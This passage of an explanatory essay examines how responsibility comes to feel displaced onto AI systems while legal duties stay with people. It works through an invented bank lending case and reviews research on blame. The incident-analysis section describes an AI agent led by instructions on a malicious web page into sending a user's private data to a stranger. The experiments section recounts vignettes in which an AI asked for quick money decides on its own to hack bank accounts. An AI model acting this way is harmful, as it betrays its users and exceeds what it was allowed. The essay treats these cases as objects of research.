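# How people come to feel that an AI system, and not they, is responsible, and why this matters when the law has not changed

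## What it means for responsibility to shift while duties stay put

Banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about people. Legal responsibility for those decisions has mostly stayed with people and the organisations they work for. But psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1990s that the people involved may come to feel that an outcome is the machine's doing and not theirs, and that onlookers may agree. Researchers in different fields use the word "responsibility" to mean different things, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

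An invented case helps keep the meanings apart. A bank buys a lending model from a software company. The model gives each applicant a score, a loan officer reads the score and sends the decision letter, and a manager in the risk department is supposed to check the results every quarter. The model scores people who have moved house often as bad risks, for no good reason. Over a year the bank turns away four hundred people who would have repaid, and nobody notices until one of them goes to a newspaper.

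A formal duty-holder is the person or organisation that law, contract or professional rules make answerable for an outcome. The bank is the formal duty-holder here. Suppose the lending rules require it to assess applicants properly, with no exception for assessments that involve software. Buying the model did not change who was answerable. The manager also has a smaller formal duty under an employment contract.

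Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which no contract can settle. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that people are to blame for harms they caused through faulty action. If the manager skipped two of the quarterly checks, the manager looks blameworthy by that test. The loan officer, who saw one score at a time, looks much less so. People often confuse moral responsibility with legal liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay compensation overlooks much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility.

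Felt responsibility is the degree to which a person involved in a decision feels answerable for its outcome. The loan officer who used to worry about a refusal may now send the letter and not think about it again. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* takes a similar idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished legal and moral responsibility from a "sense of responsibility", the habit of thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others. Saying that one accepts responsibility is weaker than feeling it. In a study the article describes, people said they accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car, yet their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

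Attributed responsibility is how much responsibility an observer assigns to each party. Readers of the newspaper story might blame the bank, the software company or "the algorithm". The rejected applicant is also an observer. In automated loan decisions, a computer can process only the kinds of data its builders equipped it to receive (Blog of the APA, 2023). An applicant with a good explanation for the house moves needs a person to hear it, and blaming the model does not help the applicant reach one.

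Felt and attributed responsibility can move in opposite directions. The officer may feel less responsible while the public blames the officer more. This happens in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone, where a human operator takes the blame for a system that the operator hardly controlled. It is reasonable for officers to feel less responsible if the bank forbids them to override the score, because they have lost some control. A drop in felt responsibility is worrying when it exceeds the loss of control, or when someone who still has the duty, such as the manager, comes to think the duty belongs to the model.

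### The parties, and the one that cannot pay

Five parties recur in this research. The developer (here, the software company) makes the AI system, and the deployer (the bank) puts it to use. The user (the loan officer) instructs the system, and the supervisor (the manager) monitors its results and can step in. The affected person is the applicant. In real cases these roles often overlap. A bank that builds its own model is both developer and deployer, and a customer who asks a bank's chatbot for advice is both user and affected person.

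The model itself is not on the list of those who can owe anything. In English law, AI systems "can neither be sued or prosecuted", in the words of the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that the legal news site Legal Cheek (2025) quoted. They lack legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company own property, owe money and appear in court. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers, starts from the same premise in its statement on AI harms, and adds that people and businesses can be liable for such harms in a range of contexts. So if the bank's customers conclude that the model is 40% to blame, there is no defendant from whom to collect the 40%. (Air Canada once suggested that the chatbot on its website was answerable for its own statements, and lost.)

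The duty can still be hard to enforce. Legal Cheek reports that the Law Commission is worried that some autonomous decisions will be hard to trace to a developer or a user, and that victims may then struggle to get compensation. Some philosophers go further and argue that there are responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine did. The bank's case has no such gap, because its duty is plain and the missed checks are on file, but people might still blame the computer.

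### The computer as scapegoat

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave an early and still influential statement of the problem in 1996, for ordinary rule-based software. She described four barriers that stop people from answering for harm. Many people contribute to a system, so no one person is obviously to blame, which she called the problem of "many hands". Developers treat bugs as natural hazards that no one could have prevented. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them. And people use the computer as a scapegoat. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the problem for machine learning.

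According to the scapegoat argument, computers take over tasks that people in positions of responsibility used to perform. When such a task goes wrong, the computer has taken the place of the person who would have been blamed, and it is the nearest cause of the harm. Once people have that explanation, they stop looking for others, and "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is an active cause of the harm, but it cannot be to blame because it intended nothing.

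People can make better excuses for failures of machine learning than for failures of older software. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. When it misses a tumour, its engineers can reply that the system is performing exactly as expected, which treats the 6% as inevitable when it results from people's choices about design and release. The bank could say the same of its four hundred applicants. A person can also be the scapegoat. In accidents with Tesla's "AutoPilot", Cooper and colleagues note, a claim that the driver misused the system can obscure responsibility for unclear or misleading design.

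Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, examined whether people mean it when they blame the computer. They interviewed 29 male computer science students about two stories. In one, a computer error exposes a cancer patient to too much radiation, and in the other, an error causes a qualified job seeker to be rejected. Each story came in three versions, with no human involved, with a low-status operator, or with an expert in charge. On average, 21% of the students consistently blamed the computer, and putting an expert in charge made no significant difference.

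The students' reasons are more informative than the percentage, which represents about six people. When students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the chain of events. When they blamed a person, 80% referred to a failure to meet some reasonable standard, such as negligence. The students seem to have used "blame" in two senses. Several may have meant roughly what one could say of Nissenbaum's bullet, that it was part of how the harm came about. A rating scale limited to the question "How much is the AI to blame?" would count that answer as moral blame.

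### Bandura's account of moral disengagement

Much of the literature draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura to explain why a person's own sense of responsibility might weaken. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) argues that people keep to their moral standards partly through self-sanctions, meaning that they expect to condemn themselves if they break those standards. But self-sanctions have to be activated, and people can avoid activating them in many ways without giving up their standards. Bandura calls these ways moral disengagement. People can redescribe the act as worthy, play down the harm or degrade the victim. They can also obscure their own part in what happened by displacing or diffusing responsibility.

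In displacement, people see their actions as coming from an authority and so not as their own. Bandura's main evidence is Stanley Milgram's work. Milgram ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and told them he took full responsibility for the consequences. Volunteers obeyed more when the authority was more legitimate and closer at hand.

Diffusion spreads responsibility among several people, so each feels less of it. Division of labour does this because each small job looks harmless and people focus on doing theirs efficiently. Group decisions also have this effect. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson let volunteers set the level of electric shock for people who performed badly at a task (no one actually received a shock). Volunteers who shared responsibility with a group chose harsher punishments than those who decided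 alone.

Both diffusion and displacement of responsibility could occur at the bank. Responsibility is diffused among the data staff, the software company's engineers, a purchasing committee and the loan officer because each did a little. A loan officer who thinks "the model turned them down" is displacing responsibility onto the model.

Bandura makes a distinction that fits office life rather well: obedient functionaries keep a strong sense of duty to their superiors but lose the sense of being accountable for the effects of what they do. If they felt no responsibility at all, they would be useless when nobody was watching. A loan officer can carefully follow every step of the bank's procedure and feel nothing about the refusals. Supervisors who want to know whether their staff still "take responsibility" could easily measure their sense of duty instead of their sense of accountability for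 the effects.

The theory comes from the study of atrocities, and it is unclear how widely it applies. Bandura (2002) argues in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that the same mechanisms work in everyday settings where decent people profit from harming others, with the tobacco industry as a leading example. But tobacco executives had plenty of evidence of harm to explain away, while the loan officer may not know that anyone has been wronged. In that case the officer has no self-condemnation to suppress, and something else must explain why they don't feel responsible, perhaps ignorance or the loss of control.

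### When the authority is a machine

Milgram's experimenter could say "I take responsibility", and volunteers could believe him, because a person can take responsibility. A lending model cannot, since it will not feel guilt or serve a sentence. If responsibility moves from a loan officer to a model, the officer has less of it and nobody else has more, whereas a boss who takes responsibility from a subordinate then holds it.

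*Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017) describes responsibility for drone strikes as passing up a chain of human command, from lower officials to higher ones, and not to the drone. On fully autonomous weapons, the article states that "Machines cannot be held responsible for their activities" but leaves open who should answer for a disaster. Treating an AI system as the authority onto which people displace responsibility therefore extends Bandura's theory and needs its own evidence.

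Displacement of responsibility could be weaker or stronger with a machine than with a boss. It should be weaker if it depends on an authority that visibly accepts responsibility. It may be stronger if it needs only a believable explanation that leaves the person out, because a machine won't object to unfair blame as a boss would.

Much then depends on how people describe the system. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces part of the trouble to the word "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use the word for the capacity to give oneself a moral law, which is a ground for holding someone responsible. A bank that attributes its error to the model's "autonomous behaviour" is using the engineers' sense, but it benefits because the philosophers' sense suggests that the model is responsible.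 The explanation leaves out the people who chose the model's objective, permissions and release date.

### Believing it and merely saying it

The officer sincerely believed that the model was responsible, but the bank's press office might blame the algorithm even though it knows the manager skipped the checks. This is strategic blame-shifting, and it calls for different remedies, because a better screen design might help the officer but won't stop the press office from blaming the algorithm. People can also plan to avoid blame before a decision is made. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) cites earlier work in which people deliberately handed choices to others to escape accountability for them.

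Cooper and colleagues say that directing blame away from people can be "either strategic or inadvertent". Their example of the strategic kind is Northpointe, a company whose tool scored criminal defendants for risk. When journalists reported that the tool was biased, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one under which the tool showed no bias. This example is not clearly strategic, because the incompatibility is real and Northpointe's staff may well have believed in their defence. An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) made a similar charge about an algorithm that affected school students in Britain, saying that the people behind it could "deftly divert responsibility to the machine". They clearly could, but it is much harder to establish what they privately believed.

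Self-deception is a middle ground. Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, uses the term for acting to keep oneself uninformed about things one does not want to know. A manager who suspects trouble and leaves the quarterly report unopened can later say truthfully that they did not know.

In many studies, researchers cannot tell whether a participant who gives the AI six out of seven for responsibility believes it or is covering for a mistake. It helps to ask participants for their reasons, as Friedman and Millett did in their interviews, and to keep answers anonymous, which removes some of the motive to lie. Observers with nothing to lose are probably sincere, but their answers concern attributed responsibility and cannot show what the loan officer felt.

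It therefore helps to ask of any study in this field whose judgement the researchers measured, about whom, and with what at stake. Friedman and Millett measured the judgement of outsiders, about a computer and the people around it, with nothing at stake. *Don't blame me* (2026) looks at people who oversee an automated system with the help of decision support that is sometimes wrong, and measures how responsible they think they are themselves. It also asked them about the AI and its developer. Those ratings did not change between conditions, so a researcher who had asked only for them would have found no shift, whatever the overseers felt about their own part. The stakes matter just as much, because a student who reads about a radiation overdose loses nothing by holding the doctor responsible, while a loan officer whose manager is asking about four hundred wrongful refusals has a job to protect.

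## Why a shift in felt responsibility can cause harm under unchanged law

In the invented lending case, the bank's duty did not change when it bought the model, but a shift in felt responsibility can still cause harm in three ways. People who feel less responsible take less care before anything goes wrong. After harm, people who blame the AI direct their claims and complaints at something that cannot pay compensation. And an organisation that accepts "the AI did it" as an explanation stops investigating before it finds out what to fix.

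Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. A manager who feels no responsibility may still check the results out of habit, and a regulator may fine the bank even if the public blames the algorithm.

### Less care before harm

Care takes effort and money. Someone has to read the quarterly report, tell a superior that the refusals look odd, or request a budget for a safeguard. People do these things partly because they fear liability and partly because they feel responsible for the outcome. If that feeling weakens, they may take less care even though their liability is the same.

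Suppose a check on the lending model costs the bank 8,000 and cuts the chance of a 1,000,000 loss to applicants from 2% to 1%. The check reduces the expected loss by 10,000, so it is worth making. But suppose the law makes the bank pay for such losses only half the time, because some applicants never find out and others cannot prove their case. The check then saves the bank only 5,000 in expected liability, which is 3,000 less than it costs. If the bank makes the check anyway, felt responsibility must be making up at least that difference.

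| Motive from liability | Motive from felt responsibility | Total | Does the bank pay 8,000 for the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | No |
| 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | No |

Felt responsibility can fall from 5,000 to 3,500 without changing what the bank does. If it falls further, to 2,500, the bank drops the check. In money terms, the bank is then 3,000 better off, because it saves 8,000 and expects to pay out 5,000 more. Applicants' expected uncompensated losses rise by 5,000. Together, the bank and its applicants are 2,000 worse off, even though no rule has changed.

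This threshold makes some research hard to interpret. If staff who work with an AI rate their own responsibility a point lower on a seven-point scale, the rating does not show how close they are to abandoning the checks. Better evidence for this step comes from experiments in which people supervise an automated system or delegate choices with real money at stake (including dishonest delegation, where the machine cheats on their behalf), because researchers can observe what people do.

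People's accounts of their own work also provide some evidence. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, participants described checking AI output before they used or shared it, and not only because they distrusted AI in general. Claims they could not trace to a source worried them most when the work was going outside the firm and they expected to be asked to justify it. People probably remember the checks they made better than the ones they skipped, but the pattern is what one would expect if care depends on feeling answerable.

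### Rules work through what people believe

The 5,000 in the table is uncertain because the manager can only guess the chance that the bank will have to pay. A manager who guesses 30% will treat liability as worth 3,000, and felt responsibility would then have to make up 5,000.

Researchers in public administration study a related idea called felt accountability, a person's expectation of having to explain their decisions to someone who has the right to ask and knows enough to judge the answer. In *Understanding Felt Accountability*, Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) adopt psychologist Philip Tetlock's idea that accountability is "a state of mind rather than a state of affairs". In *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability in the public sector*, Overman, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2021) think the effectiveness of formal rules therefore depends largely on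 how individuals perceive them.

Felt accountability and felt responsibility can occur separately. Like Bandura's obedient functionaries, a manager may fear the auditors without caring about the applicants. In the bank calculation, felt accountability affects how strongly liability motivates the manager, and felt responsibility supplies the rest of the motive. An AI system could weaken both if the manager comes to think that the model is responsible for the results.

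Schillemans and colleagues surveyed the heads of semi-independent public agencies in seven countries and received 496 complete responses. Agency heads felt more accountable to their parent ministry if they reported to it more often and if they thought it likely to use sanctions and rewards. Few said that the ministry actually used its sanctions, so much of the effect seems to come from expecting them. The agency's legal type had no significant relation to how accountable its head felt, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that formal status matters little. Legal types differed by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale in how much agency heads expected to be held to account, with a standard error of 0.59, so the true difference could be zero or large.

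The survey did not concern AI, and it measured feelings rather than conduct. Feeling accountable may also have led agency heads to report more, rather than the reverse, since some of the reporting was voluntary. But the results ease one worry about the table, which adds the two motives together even though threats can breed resentment. Agency heads who were more likely to face sanctions saw the ministry's scrutiny as more legitimate, although Schillemans and colleagues had expected them to see it as less so.

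The point at which people learn that they will have to answer for a decision also matters. Schillemans and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments, people who know beforehand that they must explain a decision, and do not know what their audience wants to hear, take in more information and think more thoroughly. People who find out only afterwards tend to defend whatever they did. A manager who had thought of the checks as the model's job would find out only when the newspaper rang that they had to answer for them.

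### Claims that go nowhere

The law usually makes the bank pay only if an applicant brings a claim. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how people reach that point through stages called naming, blaming and claiming. People must first recognise that they have suffered an injury. They must then blame a person or organisation for it and believe that something might be done about it before they ask that party for a remedy. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped seeing this as normal. Most potential disputes end in these early stages, long before anyone sees a lawyer.

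An applicant who decides that "the computer got it wrong" has named the injury but may not have blamed anyone who could put it right. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as a complaint about the weather. Complaints about an algorithm could be of the second kind. They could also be shorthand for a complaint against the organization using it. For example, telling a branch manager "your stupid computer turned me down" can start a claim against the bank. Scenario experiments can show whom people blame, but mock juries are more relevant here because jurors must turn their blame into a verdict or a sum of money. Mock juries can also reveal blame leakage, in which blame first given to the AI moves to the victim or user instead of the deployer.

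A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth illustrates how a company could benefit when the people it harms don't claim. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) recounts that families of deceased patients sued the company in 2023 over an algorithm called nH Predict. The families allege that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew it had a 90% error rate but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. Even if the allegation is true, elderly and sick people have many reasons not to appeal, and blaming a computer may be a minor one. Still, if the bank paid for only 1% of its applicants' losses, liability would give it a financial motive of only 100 to prevent them.

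Misdirected blame can make an organization less careful the next time. Suppose so many applicants give up their claims that the bank's chance of paying falls from 50% to 40%, which reduces its expected liability from 5,000 to 4,000. If felt responsibility was worth another 3,500 to the bank, the two together no longer justify making the check, so the bank stops, even though its staff feel as responsible as before.

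Public pressure can be misdirected in a similar way. If customers and journalists demand a better algorithm, the bank can buy one from a different software company, announce the change, and still not read the quarterly report.

### Inquiries that stop too soon

Investigators can always look for another cause behind the last one they found. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality* (1991), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out that they have to stop somewhere for practical reasons, which he called a "stop-rule", and that this has ethical and legal implications. "The AI did it" is a tempting place to stop because nobody loses their job over it and it is often true, though incomplete.

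*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains what an inquiry could miss by stopping at the error of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as making purchases or writing software. The error is the immediate cause of the harm, but it arises from how developers built the agent and the conditions in which it worked. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads a web page that contains malicious instructions and sends a user's private information to a stranger. The developers could have screened the agent's inputs better, and someone could have blocked its access to pages of that kind, but an investigator who wrote down only "agent error" would recommend neither change.

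Air accident investigators almost always look beyond the technical failure to decisions about things like maintenance schedules and training, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents. To do the same for AI, investigators need records of the organisation as well as the machine. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists documented safeguards, changes made after release, and how staff approve decisions or raise concerns. At the bank, the model's log would contain four hundred scores, all calculated as designed, while the evidence of the skipped checks would be in another department's files.

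Organisations also learn about problems from staff who report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A loan officer who feels that strange refusals are the model's responsibility is less likely to report them.

It is less clear how often organisations stop investigating once they have blamed the AI. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, asserts that when nobody clearly owns the AI's output, teams learn to avoid blame instead of learning from failure. This is plausible, but *HAIF* does not test it. The opposite could also happen, since people may talk more freely about what went wrong if they can blame the AI for the embarrassing part. Interviews and incident records are the natural places to look for evidence, but Ezell and colleagues note that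 public incident databases do not systematically record what investigators would need to identify causes.

A wrong diagnosis can also discourage care later. If managers conclude that models just make errors like these, they may believe the check would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.5%. They would then treat liability as worth 2,500, and felt responsibility would have to supply 5,500.

### When the duty is in dispute, or nobody has the time

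In displacement, the duty is clear and the person could carry it out, but they see it as the machine's job. An observer can easily confuse this with a responsibility gap, where people dispute whether anyone should have the duty, or with lost capacity, where the duty-holder still feels responsible but cannot carry it out.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are justly responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary device, the operating manual settles who has control. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this does not work for machines that keep learning after they are sold. One of his examples is an office lift that adapts to the traffic in the building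 and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do. A system that learns by trial and error is also bound to make errors. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

One can reply that the manufacturer did control the decision to sell a lift that learns by trial and error. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers properly might be responsible for that failure. Killoran and Park add that full traceability is rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals too, yet people in those fields are still held responsible for their decisions about design and use. This disagreement is about who ought to be held responsible, and asking people to feel more responsible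 would not settle it. If Matthias is right, asking them to do so might even be unfair. But a bank whose duty is settled can also claim that there is a responsibility gap, saying that nobody could have predicted the refusals even though a routine check would have caught them.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how people can lose the capacity to review the decisions they are responsible for. AI can make each extra decision take very little effort, but examining a disputed decision still takes a person's time. Organisations respond by keeping a human reviewer formally in place while the number of cases grows beyond what anyone could review. A clinician who reads scans with an AI's help, for example, keeps the same nominal responsibility as the caseload grows. The American health insurer Cigna reportedly had a system that let its doctors deny claims in batches,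 at an average of 1.2 seconds each. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) lists four things people need if they are to be accountable: enough understanding for the task, access to the evidence, the authority to decide, and a chance to respond. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has the authority to decide but little of the other three.

Reviewers in this position may feel so responsible that they are miserable. Overman, Neo and Hall (2026), in *The Emotional Backlash of Public Accountability*, observed police officers in the Netherlands and the United States for 98 hours and interviewed 12. They found that legal accountability can cause anxiety and distress, and that officers' reactions depended partly on how much power they had over the situation. Appealing to conscience does not help someone who already feels responsible but lacks the time. In the bank example, this is a manager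 whose felt responsibility is worth 5,000 but who does not have the 8,000 in the budget.

It is hard to tell displacement from lost capacity by watching people work. A doctor may spend 1.2 seconds on a review because they have no time, or because they think the system has already decided. One test is to give reviewers more time. If they use it to examine the cases more carefully, lost capacity was probably the problem. If they don't, displacement is a more likely explanation, though boredom or something else could also be the cause. Lost capacity may also turn into displacement, because a person who has gone long enough without being able to do a job properly may stop thinking of it as theirs.

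### A firm that is certain to pay

An economist may see no need to discuss feelings. If the bank knew that it would have to pay for every loss, avoiding liability would be worth 10,000 to it, so it would buy the check for 8,000 whatever its staff felt. With these numbers, liability is enough by itself once the bank expects to pay at least 80% of the time.

This objection is partly right, and it narrows the argument considerably. Felt responsibility should matter most for harms like wrongful loan refusals, where many victims never learn that anything went wrong, and least for harms like plane crashes, which are visible, expensive and closely investigated.

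But even a fully liable firm relies on its staff to take care, and it is well informed only if one of them tells the others. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes three answers that managers, lawyers and executives often gave when asked who was responsible for AI risk: "We have a committee", "IT says it's fine" and "We trust our people to use it responsibly". These answers are sensible, but committees usually make recommendations without taking responsibility for the risk. IT departments can judge whether a tool is secure, but not whether its use meets a professional's duties. Trust without guidance leaves each employee to set their own standard. The column reports impressions from conversations and doesn't count how often each answer came up. Still, even a bank that is certain to pay damages could plausibly give all three answers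 and have nobody who reads the quarterly report.

The economist can reply that the bank should order someone to read the report and punish them if they don't. The survey of agency heads suggests that reporting and credible sanctions would help. But the bank may only be able to see whether the manager signed the report. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for it. In Heilbrunn's imagined example, a manager follows a system's recommendation to mark an employee as underperforming and, when challenged, cites the system's indicators rather than their own judgement. Heilbrunn claims that organisations are getting better at auditability and worse at accountability, but supports this with invented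 cases and philosophy, so it remains a conjecture. Liability can replace felt responsibility when the firm can see how well its staff did the check, but it is a poor substitute when the firm can see only that they signed.

### What blame can reveal

Killoran and Park accept that an AI system cannot be responsible, but they think scholars have been too quick to dismiss public blame of AI as scapegoating. They sort this blame into three kinds and want institutions to use it to diagnose problems.

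Blame from ignorance ("I don't know how it works") points to a failure to make the system understandable. Blame from diminished control ("I couldn't change what it decided") suggests that the system was given authority that people should have kept. Condemnation ("it should never allow that to happen") means that people think the outcome crossed a moral line, so a technical repair alone will not be enough. Killoran and Park link these complaints to existing law, under which developers may face product liability and deployers may face negligence claims.

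They are right that blaming the AI can start an inquiry that nobody would otherwise have opened. The bank's failure came to light because one applicant went to a newspaper, and it hardly matters whether the applicant was angry with the bank or with its computer. The third step of the argument should therefore be about inquiries that end by blaming the AI, not about people who start by blaming it.

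The categories could also mislead an inquiry. Most of the bank's rejected applicants would probably complain that they had no idea how the model worked. If the bank read this as blame from ignorance, it would try to explain its scores better and could miss the more important fault, which was that a manager had skipped the checks. No applicant could have known about that. The loan officer's "I couldn't change what it decided" is also hard to interpret, since it might describe a real ban on overriding the score or might be an excuse. The bank would have to compare each complaint with its own records. Killoran and Park draw their categories from earlier empirical work, but they do not test whether institutions that sort complaints this way find faults sooner. The method also needs someone at the bank who reads the complaints and thinks it is their job to act on them.

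## Scenario experiments in which people blame the AI

Researchers mostly study public blame with scenario experiments. Participants read a short case in which something goes wrong, then rate how much each party is to blame, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers write several versions of the case that differ in one detail and randomly assign participants to read one of them. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the detail probably caused the difference. In the lending case, half the participants might read that the loan officer could override the model's score, and half that the bank forbade it. If the first group rated the officer's blame at 60 on average and the second group at 35, the power to override would account for the 25-point difference.

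### Who chose to hack the bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story in which Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly" and it hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. The fifty people who read this version rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1). When they explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the responses concerned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

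In a second experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Brown ordered it to hack the bank. In another, he asked only for money. In a third, he only told it about his political ambitions, and it set out to gain money and influence by itself. Later experiments added a careless developer or described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Each row of the table comes from a different group of people.

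| Version of the story | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| Brown orders the hacking, the developer knew of the danger | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The AI chooses hacking, the developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
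| Brown orders the hacking, the AI has two parts | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) | |
| The AI chooses hacking, the AI has two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | |

Brown's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the crime, but this is hardly scapegoating, because he had done much less wrong. In the version where he orders the hacking, the story even calls him "a malicious user". The AI's rise of 26 points is more interesting, since it broke into the same accounts either way. Carro and Lagnado put this down to autonomy. When people think an AI has little freedom, they look past it to whoever is giving the orders. (When they swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a man did the hacking, the man came off worse.)

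But blame ratings changed by less than a point when the AI also chose its own goal, which gave it far more autonomy. With just over fifty people in each group, a difference of about ten points could have gone unnoticed. Still, readers seem to have cared about who chose the crime, and not much about the AI's autonomy in other respects. The lending case resembles the version in which the AI chose the means, since nobody at the bank told the model to mark down people who move house. Applicants might therefore blame the model heavily, although the bank, unlike Brown in the basic story, had a duty to check the model's results.

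### Adding a developer

Readers blamed Brown 13 points less when the story included a developer who had tested the AI too little. They also rated him as less of a cause (38.1, down from 50.9) and less able to foresee the harm (25.1, down from 42.4). The AI's blame fell by 5 points, which was not significant. The drop in Brown's blame is surprising because this story also said that he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. When he had instead ordered the hacking himself, his blame stayed at about 87 with or without the developer.

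The claim that the developer changed people's view of the user and not of the AI is weakly supported. It rests on a comparison between two separate experiments, whose participants had average ages of about 38 and 46. The fall in Brown's blame was only just significant (p = .044, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time). When Carro and Lagnado tested whether Brown's blame had fallen by more than the AI's, they found no significant difference.

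The developer's ratings are easier to interpret. The developer received a blame rating of 82.2, higher than that of the AI that did the hacking, so people who blamed the AI still blamed its developer. Ratings were similar whether the developer had skipped the tests or had run them and ignored the results. Carro and Lagnado say that this runs counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people remained willing to hold humans responsible. The finding is evidence against the prediction that the public will find nobody to blame, but it can't settle Matthias's argument that blaming the manufacturer may be unjust, however many people do it.

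Describing the AI as two components had a larger effect than adding the developer. When the AI chose the hacking, Brown's blame fell to 28.2, although his conduct was the same. This comparison is also between separate groups, but here the change in Brown's blame differed significantly from the change in the AI's. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the components and leave less for the human. That would be diffusion of responsibility in an observer's judgment. If it also happens outside experiments, people might blame a bank less if it described its data feed, scoring model and letter-writing software separately, even if everything it said was true.

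### A steering wheel that vibrates

The AI in the Brown story is powerful and does something outrageous. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tests a much simpler system, a car's warning assistant. A driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The assistant, which warns by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, is either on or off, and the driver either crashes or doesn't. The 746 participants rated, from −100 to +100, how far they agreed that each party was responsible.

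After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower when the assistant had been on than when it had been off, and the assistant's 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. Ratings were similar whether the assistant used voice or vibration, so participants held it partly responsible even when it did not speak. Blame ratings followed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that participants used "responsible" to mean only "involved".

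Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the crash story with a mechanical warning system instead of an AI one. They report that responsibility was no longer shared, even though participants in both studies described the system as a tool. Turning on the AI assistant raised its responsibility rating by 47 points, while the mechanical system's rating was 14 points lower when it was on. The contrast is much weaker for the driver, whose rating was 28 points lower with the AI on and 17 points lower with the mechanical system on. The 17-point fall was not significant in the main statistical model, but its confidence interval (about 6 to 29) excludes zero and overlaps with the interval for the AI (about 17 to 38). The experiments therefore show that people hold an AI assistant more responsible than a mechanical one, but they do not clearly show that the AI excuses the driver more.

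People also gave the assistant more credit than blame. Its rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the crash happened, and after a near miss people held it about as responsible as the driver. This doesn't fit a simple scapegoating explanation, in which people would hold the machine responsible mainly when things go wrong. Longin and colleagues point out that people also give human advisers more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones.

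### An AI called Tony who plays the guitar

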